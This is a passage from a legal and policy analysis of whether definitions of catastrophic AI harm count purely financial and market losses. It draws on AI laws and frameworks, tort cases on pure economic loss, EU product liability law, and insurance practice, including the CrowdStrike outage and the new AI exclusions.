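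The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, which match OpenAI's four categories and do not include finance. An appendix lists economic security among examples of other risks that signatories should consider. This gives a developer that sees a serious risk of market disruption a basis for assessing it under the Code, but a developer could also cite the four required risks to justify never looking for one.

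Europe gets much of its information about financial failures from another law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer incidents. According to Gomez and colleagues, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and crosses thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, a duration of 24 hours or €100,000 in financial impact. The €100,000 threshold is roughly a ten-thousandth of California's $1 billion. Firms must also add together incidents that share a root cause within a six-month period.

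DORA places the duty to report on the financial firm, not on the company that built the AI model. A bank whose trading agent failed might report the incident without knowing that every other copy of the model had the same flaw. So DORA weakens the case for making AI developers report small financial losses in Europe, but it doesn't replace what a developer could learn by testing the model in advance.

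### A model liability bill

A definition matters more when it decides who pays compensation. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for any US state to adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so a victim would not need to prove that the developer was careless.

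The bill counts 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. It doesn't define "property" or exclude losses in equity value, so a court would have to choose between a narrow reading and a broad one that includes falls in value. The court might well choose the narrow reading, given how much money would be at stake.

The dollar figure applies to total damage over any twelve months, not to a single incident, so a court would add together the losses from a string of thefts from 6,000 brokerage accounts. The bill also has no conduct test. It requires only that an AI model caused the harm, so an accident during supervised trading would count if the damage was large enough.

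Another clause, which has no dollar threshold, covers significant disruption of critical infrastructure, as federal law defines it, and of "any model or asset" whose disruption would have a debilitating impact on the state's security, economic stability, public health or safety. "Model" looks like a drafting slip for "system", because the federal definition refers to "systems and assets". Either way, a payment network or a large clearing house would probably qualify. A sharp fall in prices would not qualify by itself, because the market would still be working, but it might if it forced exchanges to close or left banks unable to pay each other.

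The bill does not make clear who could then sue. It lets "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue, but it measures catastrophic harm as a total, which no single victim is likely to suffer. Suppose a model disables a clearing house and an investor loses $10,000 because a trade fails to complete. The investor could argue that this loss is part of the catastrophe. The developer would answer that the loss is not catastrophic and is purely financial, and courts often refuse compensation for such losses. State attorneys general would have an easier task, and could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap where the harm involved critical infrastructure.

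### What researchers have counted

Researchers who define catastrophe for a survey or a policy paper don't have to worry about lawsuits, and they tend to include financial loss explicitly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to estimate how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would cause within five years. The study was a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss.

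MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey's website, lists financial loss and property damage separately among ten areas of harm. "Financial loss" is broad enough to include falls in market value, although the experts may not all have read it that way. The survey classed financial losses of $100 million to $10 billion as "severe", the level below catastrophic, so California's $1 billion would not have been catastrophic. As printed, the scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, where a bad but short market disruption might well fall.

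The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as usual. They also rated finance among the most vulnerable sectors, and one participant cited market manipulation as a reason. The probability estimates combine every area of harm, so they are not evidence that the experts expect an AI-driven market crash. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have concentrated on one area, perhaps because financial harm was easy to quantify. An expert who gave dangerous capabilities a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of a pandemic, a $100 billion cyberattack, or both.

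The escalation paper, by Gomez and colleagues, also treats financial loss as a separate category of harm. It proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An incident qualifies if its harm in any one category reaches the top two levels, severe or catastrophic, of a five-level scale. That scale and the one in the expert survey both derive from an earlier framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. If the two scales also use the same dollar bands, a financial loss of $100 million would qualify, which is a tenth of California's figure.

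Their proposal would also count failures that stem from the same model within about 30 days as one incident and add up their losses. The forty banks would then be a single case, even if each lost only a modest amount. Gomez and her co-authors see the lack of such a rule in California's law as a gap. They tested their criteria on ten real incidents, including cyber-espionage, deepfakes and influence campaigns. None was a market disruption, so the test did not show how well the criteria would separate a $100 million loss that matters internationally from an ordinary bad day's trading.

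*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines a catastrophe by the response it requires, which avoids the problem of choosing a figure. It counts an event as a catastrophe if the event demands the highest level of state action, governments at first cannot manage it or mismanage it, and it causes large losses of life or "economic vitality". It names financial meltdowns from AI trading as a possible example.

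This definition would count a market collapse that forced a government to rescue banks, but not a trillion-dollar fall in share prices that needed no response. That division is sensible, but it is less useful to a developer deciding whether to file a report within 72 hours, because nobody may yet know what the government will have to do. The result would also depend partly on the government, since a well-prepared central bank might contain a shock that would become a catastrophe elsewhere.

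Global catastrophes are at the far end of the scale. In the introduction to their book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested that an event causing 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic loss would count as one, while an event causing 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not. They deliberately left the range in between vague. World share values fell by well over $10 trillion in the financial crisis that was under way when the book appeared, so that crisis would have become a global catastrophe within months if paper losses counted.

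### Comparing money with deaths

Several of these definitions pair a number of deaths with an amount of money. Dividing the money by the deaths roughly indicates how much of a definition's reach is financial. The state laws' thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people killed or seriously injured come to $20 million per person. The model bill comes to $10 million per death, Bostrom and Ćirković's upper figures to $1 million, and the expert survey to $100,000. OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" and "thousands" are too vague to calculate a ratio, but $200 billion and 2,000 people would give $100 million per person.

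Nobody proposed these ratios as the price of a life, and Saeri and colleagues caution that the harms at each level of their scale may not be equivalent. But the lower the ratio, the more of the qualifying events will be financial. If a drafter took both thresholds from the survey, the financial loss that could trigger the definition on its own would be 200 times lower, relative to the number of deaths, than under the state laws. The treatment of market losses would then matter much more.

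The last column of the table gives the most natural reading of each definition, since none of them settles every case.

| Source | Kind of loss | Figure | Would market losses count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, governance framework | Property damages or losses | $1 billion in one incident | Probably not falls in share prices, because California's exclusion applies |
| OpenAI, preparedness framework | Economic damage | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Lost output would; paper losses probably would not |
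| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | Damage directly caused by a model | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | Probably not falls in prices |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Severe harm from listed capabilities | None | Not specified |
| Meta (2025) | Economic damage from fraud and scams | None | Only losses from fraud |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Serious harm to property; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | None | A lasting failure of an exchange would; falls in prices are unclear |
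| EU Code of Practice | Four named risks, with economic security as a further example | None | Only if the developer identifies the risk |
| Future of Life Institute | Property damage; disruption of infrastructure or economic stability | $1 billion over twelve months; none for disruption | A disabled payment system would; falls in prices are unclear |
| Saeri and colleagues | Financial loss | More than $100 billion | Probably, including falls in value |
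| Gomez and colleagues | Financial loss, as its own category | Top two of five severity levels | Yes, if severe enough |
| CNAS | Loss of economic vitality | None; depends on the state response needed | A financial meltdown would; a fall in prices alone would not |
| Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) | Economic loss | $10 trillion | Probably, though they do not mention paper losses |

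## How tort law treats purely financial loss

Tort law, which decides when people who harm others must pay compensation, protects bodies and property against carelessness much more strongly than incomes and investments. Under the economic loss rule, someone who carelessly causes a stranger purely financial loss usually does not have to compensate them. *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (Cuéllar, 2019), a unanimous California Supreme Court decision, treats liability for such loss as an exception.

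Claimants can usually recover a financial loss in tort only if they themselves suffered an injury or property damage. Gómez and Ruiz (2002), in *The Plural -and Misleading- Notion of Economic Loss in Tort*, compare two employees who each lose a month's wages. The employee who missed work because someone carelessly injured him can claim his wages, but the one who missed work because someone carelessly destroyed his employer's building usually cannot.

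Lawyers use the same name for a rule about defective products. If a product fails and damages only itself, the buyer has to rely on a contract or warranty. In *Bellevue South Associates v. HRH* (Kaye, 1991), the owner of a New York housing complex sought the cost of replacing defective floor tiles from their manufacturer, and the court held that the owner had no claim in tort. A bank that licenses a trading model and loses money because the model trades badly is in much the same position. Most people who lose money in a crash, however, have no contract with the model's developer, so the rule about strangers matters more for market losses.

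### A power cut at a steelworks

In the English case of Spartan Steel v Martin (1973), one accident caused both physical damage and purely financial loss. Contractors digging up a road in Birmingham damaged a power cable, and a nearby steelworks had no electricity for more than 14 hours. Its staff had to pour out the metal in the furnace before it set. The steelworks' owner claimed for three losses.

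| Loss | Amount | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced value of the metal in the furnace | £368 | Yes, as property damage |
| Profit the company would have made on that metal | £400 | Yes, because it followed from the property damage |
| Profit on four more melts it had no power to carry out | £1,767 | No, as pure economic loss |

The company owned the metal but not the cable, so it recovered £768 out of £2,535. If the furnace had been empty, it would have recovered nothing. One of the three judges dissented because he saw no difference in principle between the £400 and the £1,767 when both were foreseeable and direct results of the same carelessness. Lord Denning, in the majority, accepted that this was a question of policy. He thought that power cuts were a hazard most people put up with, and that it was better for many customers to bear small losses than for one contractor to bear them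 all.

An attack on a broker could cause the same three kinds of loss. Suppose an AI model wipes a broker's records and the firm closes for three days. The cost of restoring the records corresponds to the £368, if records count as property. Fees on orders that were in progress and were lost with the records correspond to the £400. Commission on orders that customers would have placed during the closure corresponds to the £1,767. The state AI laws probably cover the first loss but perhaps not the second. If they don't, copying the tort rule exactly would make their harm test slightly wider, because tort law also counts income lost as a result of property damage.

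### How American courts drew the line

The US Supreme Court took a similar approach in Robins Dry Dock v Flint (1927). A company had hired a steamship, and a dry dock carelessly damaged the propeller during routine maintenance, which cost the company two weeks' use of the ship. The Court rejected the company's claim because the propeller belonged to the ship's owner, and the company's only connection to it was a contract with that owner, which the dock did not know about.

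Ultramares v Touche (1931) is closer to a market fall, because the harm came from people relying on false information. An accounting firm certified a balance sheet that showed a rubber importer as solvent when it was not, and supplied 32 copies for the importer to show to others. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on a copy when it lent the importer money, which it lost when the importer collapsed. New York's highest court held that the accountants were not liable to the lender for carelessness, but could be liable for fraud. Judge Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

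Seventy years later, the same court applied this thinking to a building collapse. In December 1997, part of a 39-storey office tower in Manhattan collapsed, and more than a dozen blocks closed for weeks. Shops that nobody could reach sued for lost income. In *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods, Inc. v. Finlandia Center, Inc* (Kaye, 2001), the court rejected their claims and allowed claims only from people who had suffered injury or property damage. The court accepted that this limit was partly arbitrary, but it found no satisfactory way to choose among everyone else who had lost money.

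The California gas case began in October 2015, when an underground storage facility near Los Angeles started a four-month leak that released about 100,000 tons of natural gas. Some 15,000 people moved away, and businesses within five miles sued for the income they lost when customers left. Cuéllar asked why a business 4.9 miles away should recover when one 5.1 miles away would not, and what the court should do about a supplier ten miles away. The claims also had no clear end date, because the businesses said trade would not return to normal while the facility stayed open. The court rejected all the claims and called its own rule only the "least-worst" available.

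New York now applies the rule even where Cardozo's reason for it does not hold. A developer claimed $16 million for delays after the city stopped its building work, blaming the poor condition of the building next door. Moulton (2026), in *1992 Third Realty LLC v Third Ave NY Realty LLC*, acknowledged that the loss fell on a single developer and not an indeterminate class, but still rejected the claim. The court had already decided that the neighbour owed the developer no duty, so its ruling on financial loss was a second ground for the decision. Even so, the ruling suggests that a New York investor could not escape the rule merely by being easy to identify.

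A few courts allow these claims more readily. In 1985 New Jersey's supreme court let an airline sue a railway after a railway fire shut the airline's Newark terminal for twelve hours, because the railway should have known that this particular kind of business would suffer. Other American courts have mostly declined to follow that decision. According to Stapleton (2002), common-law courts outside the United States rely less on a fixed rule and look at each case on its facts.

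### Whether the reasons fit a market fall

The fear of unlimited liability applies strongly to a market fall. When a share price drops, the loss reaches shareholders, pension savers, traders with contracts tied to the price, and banks that accepted the shares as security for loans. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, observes that economic losses spread more easily than physical ones and have no natural limit. The gas company's neighbours could at least propose a five-mile boundary for claims, but market losses have no comparable geographic boundary.

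Financial losses are easier to trace in a market than in a suburb. If a model publishes a false bankruptcy report at 10:05 and the company denies it at 10:40, the exchange's data will show every sale in between, and most of the direct victims will be among those sellers. Cuéllar's court left open whether its difficulties in drawing lines would "persist (or dissipate) in cyberspace". It cited a case in which Pennsylvania's supreme court let employees of a hospital group sue their employer for purely financial losses after hackers stole their personal data. So the fear of unlimited claims is strong for a general fall in prices but weaker for a short episode with a clear beginning and end.

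In 1982, the legal scholar William Bishop made a different argument, that many purely financial losses are transfers. If a careless driver causes a street closure that shuts a café, for example, its customers may eat elsewhere. Making the driver pay the café's whole loss would push him to take more care than the danger justifies. Feldthusen and Palmer make the same point in *Economic Loss and the Supreme Court of Canada* by contrasting these losses with physical damage, which permanently destroys something no matter who pays for it.

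Bishop's argument depends on the café next door having free tables. If it is full, some people go without lunch and the loss is real. Rizzo (1982), in *The Economic Loss Problem*, also complained that Bishop qualified the argument so often that its main point became unclear. Feldthusen and Palmer accept that some financial losses are real. In one Canadian case they discuss, a barge damaged a railway bridge, and a railway company that used the bridge but did not own it had to reroute its trains. The detours used fuel and time and benefited nobody. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the claim. Feldthusen and Palmer think the court should have rejected it for other reasons, including that the railway could insure more easily.

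The transfer argument separates two events that the economic loss rule treats alike. When a price falls on false news and recovers by evening, money mostly moves from people who sold at the low price to people who bought at it. A clearing house that stops working is more like the broken bridge, because firms must find slower and costlier ways to complete their trades. A definition based on Bishop's reasoning would leave out the first event and count at least part of the second, while one copied from the economic loss rule would leave out both.

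On its own, though, the argument that price losses are transfers would also exclude theft, which the state AI laws count. There are good reasons to count theft, since it takes property without consent and makes everyone spend more on guarding what they own. Some of those reasons also apply when a model deceives investors into selling for too little. Anyone who would exclude all price losses because they are transfers needs to explain why theft should count but this deception should not.

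Courts also argue that victims can insure more easily than the people who harm them. A seafood restaurant knows roughly what it earns in a month and can insure that amount, while a shipowner cannot know how many restaurants a spill might affect. Investors can protect themselves more cheaply by owning many different shares. If a forged announcement halves the share price of one company in a portfolio split equally among fifty, the investor loses 1 per cent. But owning many shares helps little when they all fall together, so the argument is much weaker for a market-wide crash. How far insurers will cover such losses is a separate question.

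The role of contract is the weakest reason here. Feldthusen and Palmer criticise a Canadian decision that made a builder pay a later owner for repairing dangerous defects. They argue that each buyer could have bargained over that risk when agreeing the price, and that the court should not have given the owner a better deal afterwards. Pedestrians, by contrast, cannot negotiate with every builder whose masonry might fall on them. If a bank's trading agent causes a crash, the bank resembles the buyer because it could have negotiated terms with the agent's developer, while other investors resemble the pedestrians. Firms that trade on an exchange fall in between if the exchange's rules already settle who pays when its systems fail.

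The economic loss rule also weakens deterrence, and the problem is worse for market harm than for industrial accidents. In the California case, the businesses warned that without liability the gas company would not take enough care. Cuéllar replied that the company still faced about 50,000 claimants alleging property damage, had spent some $450 million on remedies, and had agreed to pay $120 million more to settle with local authorities. An AI model could cause a severe market crash without injuring anyone or damaging anything tangible. The developer might then face very few claims, so a drafter of AI laws cannot play down the problem as the court did.

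Gómez and Ruiz go further and reject "economic loss" as a category. They argue that blocked access to a shop, a badly drafted will and a careless audit raise different economic problems, and that grouping them under one label hides the differences. Their objection is persuasive for financial markets, where the label covers both a brief fall in one company's share price and a week in which payments stop.

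### Where courts and legislatures allow recovery

American courts make an exception when the careless person's work was meant to benefit the claimant. In J'Aire v Gregory (1979), a landlord hired a contractor to renovate premises that a restaurant was renting. The contractor finished late, and California's supreme court let the restaurant sue him for its lost profits even though they had no contract. A developer that built a model specifically to protect a clearing house's members might owe those members a similar duty. Investors in general would struggle to show that a general-purpose model was meant to benefit them.

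Careless statements can also create liability, but only to a limited audience. When investors in a failed company sued its auditor, the California court agreed in 1992 that losses like theirs were certainly foreseeable, but refused to hold auditors liable in negligence to everyone who reads a report. It allowed claims for negligent misrepresentation only from people the auditor specifically intended to influence. This exception comes close to covering an AI service that gives a named client false figures for a planned purchase, but not a model that posts a false story publicly.

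Legislatures have sometimes allowed recovery for financial loss where courts have not. A ship collision spilled about 12 tons of a toxic chemical into the water near the mouth of the Mississippi and stopped fishing across 400 square miles. In the mid-1980s, a federal appeals court ruled that seafood restaurants and bait shops could not recover their losses. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, by contrast, claimants can recover profits lost because an oil spill damaged property or natural resources, even if the property belonged to someone else. California has a similar law for people who earn at least a quarter of their income from activities that use natural resources.

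These laws limit which losses from a spill count by naming the kind of accident, tying lost income to damaged property or resources, and, in California, restricting who may claim. A law on AI could likewise count income lost because a named service, such as a payment network, stopped working, without counting every fall in prices that followed.

Securities fraud is the main area where American investors do recover price losses. They must prove that the defendant made an important false statement or omission in connection with buying or selling a security, that the defendant had a wrongful state of mind, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss. The Supreme Court considered the last requirement, called loss causation, in Dura Pharmaceuticals v Broudo (2005). *Forgive and Forget (The Efficient Amnesiac)* (Ackerman, 2006) sets out the facts of the case.

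Investors accused Dura of being falsely optimistic about a new asthma spray. In February 1998 the company announced poor earnings, caused mainly by weak sales of an antibiotic, and its shares fell from $39 to $21. Eight months later it disclosed that regulators had not approved the spray. The price fell again but recovered almost completely within a week. The investors argued that they had lost money on the day they bought, because the false optimism had inflated the price.

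The Court disagreed. A buyer who pays an inflated price holds a share that can still be sold at that price, so the loss comes later, if at all. By then the price may have fallen for other reasons, such as "changed economic circumstances" or "changed investor expectations", as The New York Times quoted the ruling. The Court added that fraud suits are not meant to provide "broad insurance against market losses". Ackerman criticizes parts of this reasoning, arguing that the Court relied on old fraud cases that fit modern share markets badly and exaggerated how unusual the lower court's approach was. Even so, it remains hard to separate the effect of fraud from other causes, because most of Dura's fall in February followed news unrelated to the spray.

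Congress had already addressed part of the problem of paper losses in a 1995 law, which generally caps an investor's damages at the difference between the purchase price and the share's average price over the 90 days after the truth comes out. If the price recovers during that time, the cap falls. An AI law could use a similar average, but a developer that must report within 72 hours could not wait 90 days to calculate it.

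Fraud law would seldom make an AI developer pay for a market fall. Fraud requires more than carelessness, and if a model invented a story that nobody at the company knew about, investors would struggle to prove that the company had a wrongful state of mind. But the securities cases show that a legal system can limit the price losses it counts to those that someone can connect to a particular false statement.

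### Germany, Spain and the EU directive

German law reaches similar results by listing the interests it protects. Section 823(1) of the Civil Code covers life, body, health, freedom, property and any "other right", but not a person's general wealth. Germany also has its own power-cut case, which the University of Texas School of Law publishes in translation. A business that lost its electricity when a cable was damaged tried to rely on the contract for the work that had caused the damage. The court replied that the contract would then have to protect householders, tenants and everyone else who used electricity, which is close to Cardozo's worry about an indeterminate class.

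Two other provisions allow compensation for some purely financial losses. Section 826 covers people who intentionally harm others in a way that offends good morals, so it could apply to someone who deliberately used a model to manipulate a market. Section 823(2) covers people who break a law that exists to protect the claimant. If a European AI safety law names investors among the people it protects, a German court could treat a breach as grounds for compensation, even if the drafters were thinking only about reporting.

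Not every country excludes these losses. Gómez and Ruiz describe two cases with broadly similar facts, in which workers lost wages because someone else's carelessness had destroyed or closed their workplace. An Ohio court dismissed the workers' claim in 1946, but Spain's supreme court allowed one in 1986 because the harm was certain and the defendant had been careless.

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes, and its preamble states that pure economic loss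 does not by itself create liability. Someone whose savings shrink in an AI-driven crash therefore has no claim under it. Neither does a brokerage whose business data a defective AI system destroys, however large the loss, although a person who lost private files the same way probably would.

### From who may sue to what to report

Several of the courts' concerns are much weaker for a reporting rule, which determines what a public authority is told, than for the economic loss rule, which determines who can recover damages from a careless person. A developer reporting an incident needs only a rough total, so nobody has to choose between the business at 4.9 miles and the one at 5.1 miles. A court has reason to fear the number of claims when thousands of strangers have lost money, but losses that widespread give an authority more reason to want a report.

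Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that California was wise to emphasise reporting over liability. They doubt that lawsuits and insurers will do much to reduce the more complex AI risks, partly because data on past incidents are scarce, and they expect mandatory reports to help fill that gap. They also point out that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model helped write the malicious code. The paper does not specifically address market losses, but its argument applies fairly strongly to them. Where the economic loss rule bars investors' claims, fewer lawsuits will reveal what happened. If a reporting law also excluded purely financial loss, a serious market disruption could escape both liability and mandatory reporting.

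Other lessons from the courts do carry over, including the value of a clear rule. California courts once decided case by case who could claim for emotional distress, and Cuéllar recalls that the results were inconsistent and arbitrary. A developer with 72 hours to file a report has even more need of a rule it can apply quickly. Loss causation also carries over, since a report that attributes a whole day's market fall to one model will often be wrong.

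A third lesson is that the limit of liability affects companies' incentives. In the gas case, the businesses wanted that limit to be the evacuated area. Cuéllar objected that a company would then have a reason to resist evacuations, or to withhold the information officials needed to order them. Counting price falls could create a similar problem for AI. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has broken into a bank. Announcing the break-in may reduce the bank's market value by $1 billion. If that fall counted, the announcement would turn a minor incident into a catastrophe under the law, so the developer would have a reason to keep quiet. Counting the failure of a service avoids most of this problem, because an announcement doesn't change whether a payment system is working.

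A definition written for reporting may also affect liability. Lawyers could cite it as evidence of what a careful developer should have foreseen, and legislators could copy it into a liability law, where it would determine who is compensated. A drafter who wants market losses reported but not compensated can reduce that risk by stating in the law that the definition creates no private right to sue.

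## How insurance treats purely financial loss

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes others, so where tort law rejects a claim for purely financial loss, the insurer usually has nothing to pay. Even if the policyholder is liable, the standard American policy covers only bodily injury, damage to tangible property and a short list of other wrongs such as libel. A company that wants cover for financial loss has to buy separate policies, each of which covers particular causes up to a fixed sum.

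### Three claims under a standard policy

Most American insurers base their commercial general liability policies on forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO). A 2016 policy from the insurer USLI, which uses one of these forms, defines property damage as either physical injury to tangible property, including the resulting loss of use, or loss of use of tangible property that is not physically injured, as when a fallen crane blocks the door of an undamaged shop. Under the policy, "electronic data is not tangible property", and a separate exclusion excludes coverage for damages from losing, corrupting or being unable to access data.

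Suppose a company with this policy runs an AI model that harms three other firms. First, the model sends bad commands to a power station and wrecks a turbine. The wrecked turbine is physical injury to tangible property, so the insurer pays for it if the company is liable. The policy covers damages "because of" property damage, so it should also cover the station's lost electricity sales during repairs. The English steelworks likewise recovered in tort its lost profit on the spoiled metal.

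Second, the model deletes a customer database. The policy pays nothing, because the definition and the data exclusion both rule it out. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Electronic Data Liability Coverage Form* (2015), ISO wrote a separate form for companies that want this cover. Third, the model publishes a false report and a company's shares fall. Nobody has damaged a tangible thing or lost the use of one, so the property damage cover does not apply. Another part of the policy covers libel and business disparagement, so the insurer might pay if the company sued over the report. The report did not libel the shareholders, so their losses would probably not be covered.

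| Claim | Standard liability policy | Harm test in the state AI laws | Other insurance that might pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrecked turbine | Covers the turbine and the income lost as a result | Counts the turbine, perhaps not the income | The power station's own property policy |
| Deleted database | Covers nothing | Probably counts the cost of restoring it | Cyber or electronic-data policy |
| Fall in share price after a false report | Does not cover it as property damage, but might cover a libel claim by the company | Excludes it | Directors' and officers' policy, if shareholders sue |

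The second part of the insurance definition is broad enough to include some computer outages. If an attack leaves a broker's trading terminals unusable for three days, the broker has lost the use of tangible property. Insurers avoid paying for most such cases through exclusions. One is the data exclusion. Another removes coverage for loss of use caused by a defect in the policyholder's own product, unless the product suffered sudden and accidental physical injury. A drafter who copied the definition without these exclusions would count more outages than insurers intend to cover.

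The policy also defines an "occurrence", the counterpart of the "single incident" that the state laws leave undefined. An occurrence is an accident, including repeated exposure to substantially the same harmful conditions. Similar wording, without the word "accident", would help a court treat one model's thefts from 6,000 brokerage accounts as one incident, but it would not prevent every dispute. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the World Trade Center's leaseholder and its insurers fought in court over whether the two plane strikes were one occurrence or two, with about $3.5 billion at stake.

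### Where companies insure financial loss

Business interruption insurance replaces income a company loses while it cannot operate. It is usually part of a property policy, and it usually pays only if the company's property has suffered "direct physical loss or damage". Restaurants and other businesses that had to close during the pandemic in 2020 argued that they had physically lost their premises because they could not use them.

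Most American courts rejected businesses' claims that the pandemic had caused "physical loss or damage" to their property. In Consolidated Restaurant Operations v Westport (2024), New York's highest court required either a material change to the property or the policyholder's complete and lasting loss of possession. California's supreme court held in Another Planet v Vigilant (2024) that the presence of the virus generally did not count as physical loss or damage. North Carolina's supreme court sided with a group of restaurants the same year, so the meaning of the phrase is not fully settled.

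The state AI laws do not require the loss to be physical, so these rulings cannot settle what counts as loss of property under those laws. But the New York test is a useful model for money that people temporarily cannot reach. It would distinguish a stolen deposit, which is a complete and lasting dispossession, from a three-day freeze.

Other policies cover financial loss without physical damage. A cyber policy, for example, might cover the failure of a logistics platform that disrupts supply chains, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, pays when a company's faulty service or advice costs a client money. A bank that lost money through a faulty trading model might claim against the developer, who might then claim on this kind of policy. Cover for stolen money usually requires a crime policy, which most companies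 do not have, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance comes closest to covering a fall in share value. It pays legal costs and settlements when shareholders sue a company's managers, such as for exaggerating what its AI can do. But the insurer pays only what the managers or the company owe, up to the policy limit. If a company loses $4 billion in market capitalisation and settles with its shareholders for $60 million, the insured loss is at most $60 million plus legal costs. If the price fell because an outside party's AI model published false information, the shareholders may have no case against the managers.

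### Correlated loss and the CrowdStrike outage

Insurers can cover large losses if those losses strike different customers at different times. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year, and $20 million will almost always cover them. If one cause strikes all the firms together, the insurer has a 99 per cent chance of no claims in a given year and a 1 per cent chance of owing $1 billion. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but $20 million would cover only 2 per cent of the claims in a year when the loss occurred.

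The outage of 19 July 2024 showed how this can happen with software. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The crashes grounded planes, closed businesses and stopped markets, according to Gorelick (2024). S&P Global reported that CrowdStrike had about a fifth of its market and that half of the Fortune 500 were its customers, and the effects spread to companies that did not use its software.

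Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), issued five days later, estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, would directly lose $5.4 billion. The estimated loss averaged $44 million per company and $143 million per airline. Parametrix, which insures and models such outages, expected cyber policies to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the total, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, because many companies had low policy limits and had agreed to bear a large first part of any loss themselves. CyberCube, another modelling firm, estimated insured losses across the whole cyber market at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Cybersecurity Dive reported that this might be the worst single loss in two decades of cyber insurance. These figures are early estimates, not totals of claims paid.

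The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* describes the $5.4 billion as lost revenue and extra expenses, with $1.15 billion of it in the financial sector. Under the narrow reading of the state AI laws, little of that would count as damage to or loss of property. An AI model that caused an identical outage through a cyberattack could cost large companies more than five times the $1 billion threshold without meeting the harm test. The CrowdStrike outage is a better example than a fall in share prices for judging whether the word "property" is too narrow, because much of the loss was real. Cancelled flights and postponed hospital appointments left people without services they needed.

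The outage also caused a large paper loss. CrowdStrike's shares fell by about a third in just over two weeks, which took more than $20 billion off its market capitalisation. This loss would have dominated the total under a definition that counted falls in value. Such a definition would also have counted some losses twice, since investors were partly pricing in what CrowdStrike might have to pay its customers.

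AI could produce similar outages because many companies rely on a few models. Leung, Zhang and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). They concluded that this concentration was the clearest new problem for insurers, since one faulty model could cause losses at many policyholders at once. Their study relied mainly on public descriptions of policies, so it shows what insurers say they cover, not what they would pay. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that became "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

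Correlated losses are hard to insure, but they matter no less to a government. If forty banks fail together because they use the same model, the authorities have more reason to want a report than if one bank fails alone. Drafters should therefore not exclude correlated losses from a reporting law because insurers are reluctant to cover them.

### The AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026

In January 2026, ISO began offering insurers three optional exclusions for generative AI (wording reproduced in PropertyCasualty360, 2025). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, and the other two each remove part of that cover. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". A trading model that produces only buy and sell orders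 might fit this definition, since an order is arguably a response.

The broadest exclusion would remove cover for the turbine and for any libel claim over the false report. The standard policy already left out the database and never treated a fall in share value as property damage. The exclusions are therefore a poor guide to what should count as a catastrophe. They remove cover for injury and physical damage, which every catastrophic-risk definition includes, because insurers do not yet know how to price the risk from AI.

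A different exclusion affects financial loss more directly. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors and officers (D&O), professional liability and fiduciary policies in 2025. According to CSIS, the filed wording applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so directors and officers could lose their cover if a shareholder merely alleges that AI was involved.

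CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses by April 2026. More than 60 groups of insurers had filed such requests. AIG filed one but said it had no current plans to use the exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that nobody will know how widely insurers have adopted the exclusions until policies come up for renewal. ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

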